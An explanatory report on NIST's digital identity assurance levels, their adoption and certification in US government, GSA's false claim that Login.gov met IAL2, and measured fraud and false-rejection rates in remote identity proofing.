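A password used alone must have at least 15 characters, and one used with a second factor must have at least eight. Providers can't require a mixture of character types or regular changes, but they must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. They must also disable an authenticator after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker with 100 guesses has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one right.

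Limits on guessing don't help when the user hands over the code herself. In a phishing attack, a thief sets up a copy of the agency's site. The woman enters her password and the six-digit code from her phone, and the thief's server immediately passes both to the real site and logs in as her. The attack works even though she used two factors, because neither is tied to the agency's real site.

NIST defines phishing resistance as protection against fake sites that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance, and it recognises two methods. Under the WebAuthn standard, which many security keys use, the authenticator chooses a secret that matches the site's verified domain name, so a copy of the site at another address receives nothing that works on the real one. Government smart cards instead sign data unique to the current connection, so the signature is useless on any other. Codes that a user types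 in by hand can't qualify as phishing-resistant.

NIST still allows codes sent by text message or voice call over the telephone network at AAL1 and AAL2, but classes them as restricted. An agency that uses them must understand and accept the risk, and acknowledge that it will probably grow. NIST doesn't allow email codes for login at any level.

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a person can use in place of a password. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync across a user's devices through a cloud service. In April 2024, NIST added rules for synced keys in a supplement to the previous revision (NIST, 2024). It withdrew the supplement in August 2025 because Revision 4 had replaced it. A synced passkey can reach AAL2 if the user must unlock it with a PIN or biometric. It can't be used at AAL3, which requires a key that can't leave the device. Syncing helps people who lose their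 phones, but it also gives attackers another place to steal the key from.

A face or fingerprint isn't a secret, so it counts toward login only together with a physical authenticator. Providers can't use voice comparison. The false match limit is again 1 in 10,000, but here the system must meet it for every demographic group. The user must always have a non-biometric alternative.

Session limits protect against someone taking over a computer after its owner has logged in. At AAL2, a user may be able to resume a session that timed out through inactivity with just a password or biometric. At AAL3, the user has to repeat the full login.

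### What an assertion must survive

An agency that uses an outside identity provider never sees the login, only the assertion that reports it.

At FAL1, the identity provider signs the assertion. The agency checks the signature, confirms that the assertion is intended for it, and refuses to accept the same assertion twice. One assertion can still be valid at several sites, so a dishonest site that receives it might try to use it at another of those sites.

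FAL2 limits each assertion to one recipient and adds strong protection against injection, in which an attacker inserts a forged, stolen or altered assertion into his own session with the agency. One defence is that every federated login must begin at the agency, which can then reject any assertion it didn't request.

The two organisations must also have a trust agreement in place before anyone logs in. It sets out what each side can expect, including the assurance levels they will use. At FAL1, a user can create such an agreement by choosing to log in to a new site with an existing account.

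None of these checks would stop an attacker who had taken control of the identity provider. He could issue false assertions with valid signatures, each addressed to the right agency and answering a real request. FAL3 therefore requires the user to prove directly to the agency that she controls an authenticator. The assertion can identify this authenticator, or the agency can keep its own record of an authenticator tied to her account. NIST calls the second kind a bound authenticator, and an attacker inside the identity provider would still need to obtain it. FAL3 also requires the organisations to set up their identifiers for each other manually.

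An agency can require different levels for different actions on the same site. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a dam whose operators can view its status after an AAL2 login but need AAL3 to change the flow of water. If an operator has logged in at a lower level, the agency can ask the identity provider for a stronger login. The provider must report the level the operator reached, even if it is lower than the one requested.

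### The attackers each level is meant to stop

Temoshok and colleagues designed IAL1 to limit "highly scalable attacks", such as automated enrolment, and to protect against invented identities and the use of stolen personal details. A criminal with a list of 50,000 names and Social Security numbers can submit applications by computer, but the list isn't enough if each application also needs a code from a phone or a match to a face.

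IAL2 is meant to limit scaled and targeted attacks, including basic forgery, stolen documents and simple forms of deception. IAL3 is meant to limit attacks by more sophisticated attackers, who may have excellent forgeries. It requires applicants to appear at a place the provider controls, deal with a trained agent and leave a biometric sample. The sample also makes it harder for a real applicant to later deny enrolling.

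Higher authentication levels (AALs) also require an attacker to have better capabilities and more resources. A stolen password may be enough at AAL1. A phishing site that relays codes can still defeat a basic AAL2 login, while at AAL3 the attacker would normally need the physical device and the means to unlock it. The federation levels protect against more specific attacks, with injection addressed at FAL2 and a compromised identity provider at FAL3.

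These descriptions give a relying party some idea of the protection each level offers, but they assume that attackers can be ranked by skill and effort, and some can't. At IAL2, a posted code is a good defence against someone who attacks thousands of accounts from abroad, because he can't easily collect the letters, but a poor one against the applicant's brother, who may need no skill to open her post. NIST acknowledges this weakness and tells organisations that expect such attacks to offer other methods or add controls.

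The ranking can also become outdated. A convincing fake video once took considerable skill to make, but may now be cheap enough to use in large numbers. A sophisticated attack would then have become a scalable one, even though the wording of the levels hadn't changed.

### Measured outcomes and prescribed methods

NIST sets limits on measurable outcomes for biometric matching, spoof detection and document scanning, and largely leaves the choice of algorithm to the provider. A laboratory can measure whether a product accepts 4% of spoofs or 9%, for example. The forged-media tests also produce a measurement but have no pass mark.

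Most of the other requirements prescribe a method. They include the number and strength of documents, the agent's presence at IAL3, the two factors at AAL2, the key that can't leave its device at AAL3, and the rule that a federated login must begin at the agency. Session times and password lengths are numbers, but they too prescribe what a provider must do, and nobody has to measure how many intruders they keep out. NIST defines phishing resistance by its result but accepts only two ways of achieving it.

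The measured limits also do little to distinguish the levels. The 1 in 10,000 limit for matching faces is the same at IAL1 and IAL3, and a document scanner has to meet the same standard wherever a provider uses it. The technical requirements for each type of authenticator are mostly the same at every AAL. The levels differ mainly in method, such as how much evidence the provider collects, where it meets the applicant and what kind of key she holds. The spoof-detection limit applies only to remote capture, so at IAL3 the agent's inspection takes its place.

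NIST defines each level by the methods a provider must use, not by an overall error rate. An outside assessor can check whether an IAL2 provider collected two documents and used an approved way of matching them to the applicant. The provider doesn't have to show that fewer than, say, one in 1,000 of its accounts belong to impostors, which would be very hard because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer until someone discovers the fraud. The levels therefore depend on NIST's judgement that the required methods usually stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

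### Levels for a whistle-blowing site

The inspector general's office rates the possible harm as high because an intruder could expose an employee who reported her superiors, and she might lose her job or face worse. The usual mapping would give the site IAL3, AAL3 and either FAL2 or FAL3. But the site doesn't need to know who she is, so it has no IAL.

AAL3 is appropriate because the login is the only thing that connects her to the report. She shouldn't use her government smart card, which would identify her, so she needs a separate hardware key. Some employees won't have one, and the office might accept AAL2 with a phishing-resistant login so they can still report.

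If the office runs its own login, it needs no FAL. An outside identity provider would learn that she uses the site, which is a good reason to avoid one. If the office has to use one, FAL2 ensures that each assertion is addressed only to the office and that the account identifier doesn't contain her name or email address in plain text. The site would then have AAL3 and FAL2 but no IAL. If the office later offered rewards, it would have to know whom to pay, but it could require identity proofing only for people who claim one.

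## How the levels became requirements and who checks them

NIST writes the requirements for each level, and the White House made them binding on agencies, which NIST can't do itself. NIST also doesn't certify the providers that claim to meet the requirements. Private assessors do much of that checking.

### From guidance to obligation

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes each agency head responsible for security in proportion to the harm that unauthorised access could cause, and assigns NIST to write the standards. In May 2019, OMB memorandum M-19-17 required agencies to implement NIST's identity guidelines and any later version of them, according to *Identity Verification* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Revision 4 therefore applied to agencies without a new memorandum.

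NIST sets no deadline for adopting a revision, but Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that certifies identity services, points to OMB's Circular A-130, which gives agencies one year from publication. For Revision 4, that year ended around 1 August 2026.

Later that month Vought (2026), the director of OMB, set more specific deadlines in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*. He gave agencies 240 days, until late April 2027, to run NIST's risk process on their public-facing services that have a login or an identity check, and to select levels for them. Agencies had been told to do this since 2019, so the new deadline suggests that OMB doubted they all had.

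Vought also required most agencies to offer Login.gov, a sign-in service that GSA runs, wherever members of the public log in. If a site also needs identity proofing, the agency must use Login.gov's unless it doesn't suit the site's users, risks or operations. This replaced M-19-17's instruction to use shared federal or commercial identity services where possible. The rest of M-19-17 still applies.

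### What an assessor examines

A guideline of several hundred pages is hard to audit against until someone breaks it into separate checks. NIST did this for Revision 3 in 2020 by publishing conformance criteria for the proofing and login volumes. The criteria list each mandatory requirement and suggest how an assessor could test it. They were informational, so they added no new requirements. For Revision 4, NIST included conformance criteria in an online resource hub launched in October 2026, according to *NIST launches resource hub to support SP 800-63-4 implementation* (Singal, 2026).

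Kantara runs the certification programme with its own criteria. Biometric Update's *Slandala approved by Kantara Initiative as assessor for digital identity frameworks* describes it as the only organisation the US government has authorised to provide such a framework. Kantara accredits outside firms, such as the consultancy Slandala, to do the assessments, then decides whether to grant its Trust Mark. In October 2020, Biometric Update's *Kantara and SAFE Identity to support each other's digital identity trust marks* quoted Kantara's director as saying that it had written criteria for each mandatory requirement so that different assessors would work consistently.

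In its login volume, for example, NIST requires a successful login to produce an identifier that stays the same each time the subscriber returns to the same agency. Kantara Initiative's *NIST SP 800-63B (rev.3) SAC & SoCA v4.0* (2020) turns this into criterion 63B#0020, under which the provider must ensure that a given person and authenticator produce a consistent identifier. An assessor could check this by logging in twice and comparing the results.

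NIST's next two clauses allow pseudonymous identifiers and recommend that providers not reassign one person's identifier to someone else. Kantara has no criterion for either clause because neither is a requirement, so a provider could reassign identifiers and still pass. Revision 4 also contains many recommendations, including the 24-hour session limit at AAL2, and an agency that wants a provider to follow one may have to ask about it separately.

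### What a certificate covers

A Kantara certificate applies to one named service for a limited time. Kantara Initiative (2024) approved One Kosmos Inc.'s "BlockID Verify and Authenticate Service" as a full service under Revision 3, at IAL2 and AAL2, from 10 December 2024 to 31 December 2025. The certificate lists no federation level. Kantara also carries out annual conformity reviews.

Some certificates cover only part of what a credential service provider does. According to a company announcement in FF News, Kantara's board approved the identity verification firm Socure at IAL2 as a "component service". An agency that buys a component must make sure something else meets the remaining requirements. The programme is fairly small. Kantara Initiative (2024) counted 32 services, and that year's newcomers included one at IAL3.

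The agency still has to decide which level it needs, because a certificate describes the provider's process and not the agency's risks. Vought leaves that decision to agencies even when they use Login.gov. An agency that needs extra protection against fraud should add it to its own systems where practical, rather than reject Login.gov accounts outright. An agency that offers several ways to log in must try to keep their levels as equal as possible, because an impostor could otherwise choose the weakest.

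### Health care and the states

Other sectors have written the levels into their own rules. The Drug Enforcement Administration's rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances took effect in June 2010. A doctor can sign such a prescription electronically if she uses a two-factor login and an approved organisation has checked her identity at Level 3 or above on the old four-step scale. A hospital can instead check its own doctors. The rule cites a 2008 draft of NIST's guideline, so when NIST dropped the four-step scale in 2017, the rule still referred to a level that NIST's current guidelines no longer defined.

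In January 2022, the federal health technology office and its partner published the first Common Agreement, the contract for TEFCA, a national network for sharing medical records. A company that helps patients retrieve their own records through the network must first have those patients' identities verified to IAL2. The hospital that sends the records never meets the patient, so it relies on another organisation's check.

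Biometric Update's *Login.gov records state-level wins amid wider efforts to achieve IAL2 status* reported in August 2024 that Login.gov was gaining state customers, although it did not yet have an IAL2 certificate. By December 2025, it served 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025).

Other states hired ID.me, a private provider that uses face matching, to check people who claimed unemployment benefits. *Key Events of the IRS's Planning Efforts to Implement Login.gov* (Hill, 2023) records that ID.me already had an IAL2 certificate in 2019. In April 2022 Congress began investigating ID.me after reports that claimants faced long delays, and in November found that the company had overstated its capacity to verify people in the states that used it. NIST's levels don't measure how many people a provider can verify in a week, so the certificate gave no evidence of that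 capacity.

### Levels in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 has three levels, low, substantial and high. Each level covers enrolment, credential management, login and the organisation behind them, so the EU still uses a combined scale like the one NIST abandoned in 2017. A member state notifies its national scheme at a level, and experts from other member states review it. A public service that requires substantial or high must then accept another country's scheme if it is at or above the required level. Accepting a scheme at the low level is voluntary.

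The UK separates identity checks from logins, as NIST does. Under Good Practice Guide 45, the UK guidance on identity checks, assessors score five things: the strength of the evidence, whether it is genuine, whether the identity has existed over time, the risk of identity fraud, and whether the person matches the identity. A provider can reach each of four confidence levels (low, medium, high and very high) through several combinations of scores, called profiles, so a better score on another part can sometimes make up for weaker evidence. A companion guide grades authenticators as low, medium or high.

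| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | IAL1 to IAL3 | Low, substantial or high, as part of one combined level | Low, medium, high or very high |
| Login | AAL1 to AAL3 | Included in the combined level | Low, medium or high |
| Outside check | Assessors accredited by Kantara | Peer review by other member states | Accredited certification bodies |

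The middle levels differ in detail, although they look equivalent. In Revision 3, IAL2 required someone to compare the applicant with her evidence, either in person or by biometrics. The EU's technical rules mention comparing physical characteristics only at the high level. At the substantial level, a scheme must check that the evidence is genuine or exists in official records, and take steps against lost or stolen documents. A scheme could therefore meet the requirements for substantial but fail those for IAL2. Mutual recognition in the EU also covers only schemes that member states notify, so it does not cover an American IAL2 account.

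The meaning of a level can also change between revisions. GAO notes that under Revision 3, a provider at IAL1 collected no identity evidence and users could say anything about themselves. Revision 4 requires evidence even at IAL1. If a certificate or contract gives only the level, readers can't tell which revision's requirements apply.

### Login.gov's claim to meet IAL2

Login.gov's history shows how these checks work when a provider makes a false claim. GSA launched the service in 2017 to let people use one account across many agencies. In 2019 the document authorising the system to operate included a statement by GSA's chief information officer that it could support IAL1 or IAL2.

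Login.gov couldn't support IAL2. According to GAO, a user uploaded pictures of her driving licence or state identity card. Contractors checked the card for tampering and compared her details with commercial and state records. They also checked that her phone number belonged to her, and Login.gov sent a code to the phone. These steps could show that the card was genuine and that the user had the right phone, but not that she was the person pictured on the card, because nobody compared her face with the picture.

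GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates the agency from within, began an evaluation in April 2022 after GSA's lawyers reported possible misconduct. Its March 2023 report, *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, found that Login.gov had never included the physical or biometric comparison for its customers. Yet in 18 of the 22 agreements that the inspectors examined, GSA claimed that Login.gov met IAL2 or was consistent with it. MeriTalk's *GSA officials misled federal agencies on Login.gov compliance* dates those 18 agreements to between September 2018 and January 2022. GSA had billed the customer agencies over $10 million, and 906,187 users were affected as of May 2022.

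The evidence suggests more than a misunderstanding of the rules. GAO writes that Login.gov officials learned in 2020 that IAL2 services weren't available. GSA told its customers this in February 2022 and continued to bill them. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to GSA Re Login.gov* quotes a GSA official, Mr Hashmi, who testified that the problem went beyond noncompliance "and into knowing misrepresentation".

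Staff gave the inspectors two reasons: they were concerned about equity in face matching, and they believed that Login.gov met the "spirit" of the standard. The equity concern was serious, and Revision 3 already let agencies act on it by documenting a compensating control. The inspectors found no record of one for the missing comparison. A record would have let customer agencies judge for themselves whether the substitute was good enough, but they had only the false claim that Login.gov met IAL2.

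### Why the missing comparison was detectable

NIST had published a requirement for a specific step, and anyone who knew the requirement could see that the step was missing, because users who created an account were never asked for a selfie. The inspectors only had to compare the system with the text of the requirement. They didn't need to find an impostor or estimate how many had got through, and GSA couldn't defend its claim by pointing to a low rate of fraud.

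The IRS had done the same years earlier. Hill's timeline begins in June 2019, when the IRS looked at three providers and found that only one had an IAL2 certificate and that Login.gov didn't. In January 2020 IRS executives acknowledged that Login.gov didn't meet IAL2 and that GSA hadn't hired an outside assessor. An assessor started work that August and concluded in April 2022 that it couldn't certify the service at IAL2.

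So the fault was visible for years before the inspector general reported it, yet agencies kept signing agreements. This suggests that many of them trusted GSA's claim and never asked for a certificate, understandably, since GSA is a fellow agency and had written the claim into the agreements.

### The argument over comparable strength

In August 2022 GSA changed its argument and asked OMB to confirm that Login.gov's fraud and security controls provided security comparable to IAL2 without remote biometrics. OMB assembled a panel of specialists from its own staff and other agencies, and Hill reports what the panel found in September.

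The panel agreed that Login.gov broke the rules in two respects. It didn't compare the applicant with her evidence biometrically, and it didn't collect two required pieces of "fair" evidence directly from her. The panel nevertheless concluded that Login.gov's controls achieved the strength that NIST intended. It made this conclusion conditional on four improvements to the anti-fraud programme:

- a dedicated team should monitor identity evidence for high-risk activity
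- Login.gov should set a retention period for evidence that balances privacy against security
- it should measure overall fraud rates in proofing and login
- it should keep developing its fraud monitoring and detection

The third condition, that Login.gov start measuring its overall fraud rate, weakens the panel's conclusion, because the panel probably had no such rate to rely on when it judged the service comparable. By June 2023 Login.gov hadn't fully implemented any of the four conditions.

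The IRS disagreed with the panel. Its executives wrote in a November 2022 memorandum that fraud controls "are not a substitute for non-compliant IAL2 implementations" and warned that criminals would exploit taxpayer data. The Treasury had directed the IRS to consider using Login.gov for the 2023 tax season. The IRS used it for two services at IAL1 and continued to prepare for IAL2. In January 2023, the IRS rehearsed with GSA how to respond to fraud and found numerous gaps. An unsigned assessment from March rated Login.gov "not ready" in three of four areas. Later that month, GSA postponed the launch for IAL2 services, citing the risks of deploying during the busiest part of the tax season and the lack of an agreement on sharing taxpayer data.

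Everyone, including GSA, eventually agreed that Login.gov lacked the comparison. But two groups of informed officials looked at much the same system and disagreed about whether it was as strong as a service with the comparison, which depended on how often impostors succeeded. I think the record suggests that the IRS was right to be cautious, because the improvements the panel had relied on were still unfinished nine months later.

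### Certification and the two products

To add the missing step, GSA let users choose from the start to prove their identity at a post office, where a clerk compares them with the photograph on their card, and in May 2024 it began testing selfies for remote users. Meanwhile, GAO found that 21 of the 24 largest agencies used Login.gov, and that 12 of them cited its failure to meet NIST's guidelines as a problem. The Small Business Administration had paused its plans to use the service. The Treasury used Login.gov for about ten applications at IAL1 and paid ID.me for about 15 at IAL2.

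From 2020 to 2023, agencies spent nearly $210 million on commercial identity verification and $32.5 million on Login.gov, according to GAO figures cited in Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*. Some of the commercial spending would have happened anyway, since agencies also complained about Login.gov's price and technical problems.

GSA (2024) announced on 9 October 2024 that Login.gov had been certified at IAL2 for both remote and in-person proofing. Remote users now take a live selfie, and software compares it with the photograph on their identity document. Kantara's public list dated the approval from 25 September (Biometric Update, *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*). GAO confirmed the certification just before it published its review.

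GSA let agencies choose the stricter check or stay with the existing one (Government Executive, 2024). The *Program Roadmap* lists three products: login only, "basic" identity verification, and "enhanced" verification at IAL2. Users can visit a post office under either of the last two. An agency can reasonably choose the basic product if a mistake would do little harm. But "verified by Login.gov" doesn't show which check a person went through, so an agency that accepts existing accounts must also ask for the level.

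### Where Revision 4 conformance stands

Revision 4 changed the requirement at the centre of the case, so a provider can now reach IAL2 without comparing faces, for example by using a code sent by post. In 2022, an auditor could establish a violation by finding that a provider required no selfie, but an auditor today would also have to check whether the provider properly offers one of the other routes.

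Kantara had to rewrite its criteria before anyone could assess providers against these changes. It published the identity proofing criteria in March 2026, as Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework* reports. The criteria for authentication and for the risk management volume followed by July, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, and providers could then apply for assessment of their proofing and login against Revision 4. By then, agencies had only weeks left of the year that Circular A-130 allows.

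Hogan (2026) told partner agencies in *A Note from Acting Assistant Commissioner Greg Hogan* that Login.gov was already undergoing an outside assessment through Kantara while Kantara was still finalising its process. Login.gov was also seeking to renew its Revision 3 certificate and had begun to limit each user to one account verified at IAL2.

A later newsletter, *New ID type* (2026), described Login.gov as fully aligned with Revision 4 from 31 July 2026, based on the service's self-assessment. This is more open than the old agreements because agencies can see who made the judgement, but it still isn't a certificate. A month later Vought wrote that Login.gov "should maintain an independent assessment" of its processes, but he set no deadline and didn't tell agencies to ask for the result before relying on the service.

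## What a met level fails to guarantee

A provider can follow every rule for a level, pass an outside assessment, and still open accounts for impostors or turn away genuine applicants. Because NIST mostly prescribes methods, a level protects people only as well as those methods work against the attackers a provider faces at the time.

### Questions whose answers leaked

For years, agencies checked identities online by asking people about their finances. This method, called knowledge-based verification, assumes that only the real person knows the answers. The IRS's Get Transcript service, for example, asked for the amount of the user's monthly car payment, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). But thieves could find many of the answers with ordinary online search tools, according to FCW's *IG* (2016).

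FCW reports that intruders may have got into 724,000 accounts and failed to get into another 576,000, a success rate of about 56%. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016) gives an IRS estimate that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers couldn't get through. The check therefore admitted roughly 78% of real taxpayers and 56% of thieves, so it did little to separate the two groups. The comparison is rough, because some of the 724,000 cases may have been relatives or tax preparers who used one email address for several people. The IRS linked about 252,400 suspicious tax returns to the breach and stopped most of them, but it paid $490 million in refunds on 63,000.

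TIGTA found that the IRS's process for Get Transcript didn't meet NIST's standard even for a single-factor login, so the case doesn't clearly show a conforming method failing. NIST's 2017 guidance is better evidence against knowledge-based identity questions. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) reports that the guidance effectively barred agencies from using them for sensitive services. Also in 2017, thieves stole a large amount of personal data from Equifax, one of the credit agencies that federal agencies relied on for identity checks.

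When GAO reviewed six agencies two years later, only GSA and the IRS had stopped using the questions for the services it examined. The Department of Veterans Affairs still used them for some people. The SSA and the Postal Service intended to cut back but had no specific plans, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) didn't intend to stop. Officials cited the cost of the alternatives and applicants who had no suitable mobile phone. NIST told GAO that its guidance was already comprehensive, but later issued more. GAO has since closed all its recommendations as implemented, although CMS's parent department didn't give GAO a plan for phasing out the questions until October 2023, six years after NIST's guidance.

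Dropping a method also does nothing about the accounts already opened with it. An impostor who answered the questions correctly in 2015 keeps her account until someone checks it again. The questions failed because the answers had leaked, and AI tests can become unreliable for the same reason.

### Text-message codes

In 2016, NIST tried to phase out login codes sent by text message. It called the method "deprecated" in a draft of Revision 3 and said future releases wouldn't allow it. *NIST is No Longer Recommending Two-Factor Authentication Using SMS* (Schneier, 2016) quotes the passage. The proposal drew enough of a reaction that NIST published an explanation, which *NIST Recommends Against SMS as Second Authentication Factor* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2016) dates to 29 July.

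NIST gave two reasons. The first was that some phone numbers belong to internet calling accounts that people open with a password, so someone who logs in with a password and a code sent to such an account may be using two passwords. The second was that attackers were getting better at redirecting or intercepting text messages in bulk. A phone thief has to get close to the victim and act before she notices, but someone who intercepts messages can work from home and target thousands of people.

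The final version of Revision 3, in June 2017, was milder and only classed text-message codes as "restricted", the status they still have in Revision 4. So a method that NIST had expected to ban still satisfies AAL2 in December 2026. There is a reasonable case for allowing it, because a password with a text code is harder to defeat than a password alone, as NIST said even when it proposed to phase the codes out. But AAL2 also covers logins with a phishing-resistant security key, and an agency that knows only the level can't tell which of the two a user has.

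### Suspicious accounts at IAL2

Login.gov's earlier claim to meet IAL2 was false, but by April 2025 the service had been certified at that level for about six months. That month, someone flagged numerous potentially fraudulent accounts that had passed its IAL2 process. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated and confirmed that the accounts showed signs of fraud. Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* bases this account on a GSA document justifying limited competition for a contract. GSA redacted who was responsible and how they did it, and the article doesn't say how many accounts were involved.

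The incident shows that an IAL2 account can belong to an impostor even when an outside assessor has approved the process that produced it. Without a count, it can't show that IAL2 is weak. Login.gov has more than 100 million user accounts, according to its *Program Roadmap*. Only some of them are at IAL2, but "numerous" could be a very small share even of those. NIST says only that IAL2 should limit attacks, so a few successful ones are compatible with the standard.

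GSA wanted more assurance than the certificate provided. Its anti-fraud team concluded that relying on one verification method at any stage left the system exposed, and GSA decided to add a second layer of checks to face matching. It also asked contractors to authenticate documents with 99% accuracy when the pictures are good, a much stricter target than NIST's 10% limit on document-scanning errors. Biometric Update's *Xcelerate and Socure win $163M Login.gov identity proofing contract* reports that GSA awarded a five-year, $163 million order for remote proofing and AI-based fraud detection in July 2026.

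The amount of fraud also depends on who applies, which no provider controls. Suppose a provider's checks stop 90% of impostors and pass 90% of legitimate applicants. If a million people apply and 1% of them are impostors, the provider opens 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 891,000 legitimate ones, so about 0.11% of its new accounts are fraudulent. If a generous new benefit attracts criminals and 20% of applicants are impostors, it opens 20,000 fraudulent accounts and 720,000 legitimate ones. The fraudulent share is then 2.7%, about 24 times as high, although the provider's checks and assurance level haven't changed.

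### How often remote checks reject real people

Remote proofing with a selfie spread quickly during the pandemic, before much public evidence existed on how well it worked. Arun Vemury, an adviser on identity technology at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told reporters that "we don't really have a lot of information", according to Government Executive. GSA then ran its own study with university researchers.

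*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people across the United States and its territories, whom GSA recruited between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and take selfies for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person with a matching document. A rejection could arise at any stage of the process, for example from a blurred picture or a failed document check, face match or check for a live person.

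The researchers also tested whether the products treated groups equally. Small groups can have unusual error rates by chance, so the researchers redrew their sample 1,000 times and measured how much the groups' rates varied. They used this variation to calculate a margin for each product, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the overall rate by more than that margin. The products appear under code names.

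| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range that counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (more rejections) |
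| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten. Hedgehog rejected more than half, but fairly evenly across groups, so no group fell outside its range. A product can therefore pass a test of equal treatment while rejecting most genuine people.

A result inside the range is also weak evidence of equal treatment. Badger could have rejected 22% of a group, against 14.3% overall, and the researchers would still have attributed the difference to chance. NIST's rule for biometric matching allows no group to do more than 25% worse than the whole population. If that rule applied to the whole process, the limit would be about 17.9%. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, which made the margins wider. Three other products came close to the upper limit for that group.

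The true rejection rates could be higher or lower than these. Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up before finishing all five products, and those people may well have found the technology harder to use. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad picture, as a real applicant might. The study also doesn't report how many impostors each product would accept. The researchers included some known fraudulent attempts so that vendors couldn't simply tune their products to be lenient, but left those attempts out of the results. Marmot may have a low rejection rate because it is accurate, or partly because it is easy to fool.

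Fatima and colleagues defend a 10% error rate by arguing that in-person checks are less convenient and that checks using only a name, birth date and Social Security number are more vulnerable to fraud. Fatima and colleagues expect that comparing documents with official records, such as those of state licensing offices, would improve the results. GSA planned to use the findings to set requirements for later purchases.

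NIST's own limits allow a rejection rate close to that of the best product in GSA's study. A provider may reject up to 10% of genuine documents during scanning and 1% of genuine faces during matching. At those limits, if the errors are independent, it will reject 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or about 11%, of genuine applicants, before counting anyone the spoof check turns away. At IAL2 an applicant may have another route, such as a code sent by post, but only if the provider offers one.

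### The Homeland Security tests

DHS has tested the parts of remote proofing separately at a Maryland laboratory. The first round used 1,000 real identity cards and 1,000 fakes to test document checks, 1,633 volunteers to test face matching, and 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks to test spoof detection, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS withheld the detailed document results to avoid helping fraudsters, though Vemury called the error rates "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

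DHS ran a second round of tests in 2025, with a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers and 16 vendors took part. Face matching did best. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine users.

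Even good face-matching systems were weaker against an impostor who resembled the victim. When the impostor came from the same demographic group, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. Shufti, one of the leading vendors, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 covers impostors who aren't trying to resemble anyone, so a system can meet it and still do considerably worse against a thief who chooses victims who look like him.

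Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum standard and four rejected too many genuine cards. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Among the better systems, Microblink's accepted 0.88% of fakes, while Incode's rejected very few genuine cards but accepted 13.79% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

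NIST took its 10% limits for document scanning from DHS's first round of testing. Incode's system would exceed the limit for accepted fakes on the second round's forgeries, though it might pass on an easier set. A laboratory that supports criminal investigations helped DHS get its fakes, so they may have been better than most that a provider sees.

The results for spoof detection fell in between. Active systems, which ask the user to do something in front of the camera, were better at stopping attacks than passive ones, which only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for security, compared with only one of the 12 passive systems. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just missing the minimum standard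 for ease of use.

Active systems can be harder for older people. In DHS's first round, these systems had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. This difference would matter to an agency that pays retirement benefits, because nearly all its applicants are in the older group.

These results suggest that agencies don't always have to trade security against access. Within a single product the trade-off is real, since a vendor can usually stop more impostors by rejecting more genuine users. The IRS expected this when it strengthened Get Transcript. It predicted that more than 22% of taxpayers would fail the new login, though they could still get a transcript by post. But products differ so much that a poor one can be worse on both counts, like the document checker that rejected nearly everyone and still let fakes through. An agency could gain more from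 choosing a better product than from changing its level.

### NIST's replies

NIST calls it "impractical" to design levels that cover every risk an organisation will face, and describes its approach as based on risk rather than compliance. It keeps the levels because they give organisations a starting point and a common structure for working together. Several additions in Revision 4 respond to the problems above.

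Measurement is probably the most useful safeguard. NIST requires agencies to run a documented programme of continuous evaluation, which could reveal that a method is becoming outdated or that fraud is rising before the next revision of the guidelines. But NIST recommends particular metrics without requiring them, and it sets no maximum fraud rate for agencies or providers, so two services could measure fraud at 0.1% and 3% and both remain at IAL2.

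Some of the metrics can also mislead. NIST expresses confirmed fraud as a percentage of all identity checks and logins. Suppose a provider opens 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them for impostors, and handles 900,000 legitimate logins over the same period. Its fraud rate on this measure is 0.1%, although 1% of its new accounts are fraudulent. NIST separately suggests counting suspected or reported fraud for each type of proofing, which could reveal the problem.

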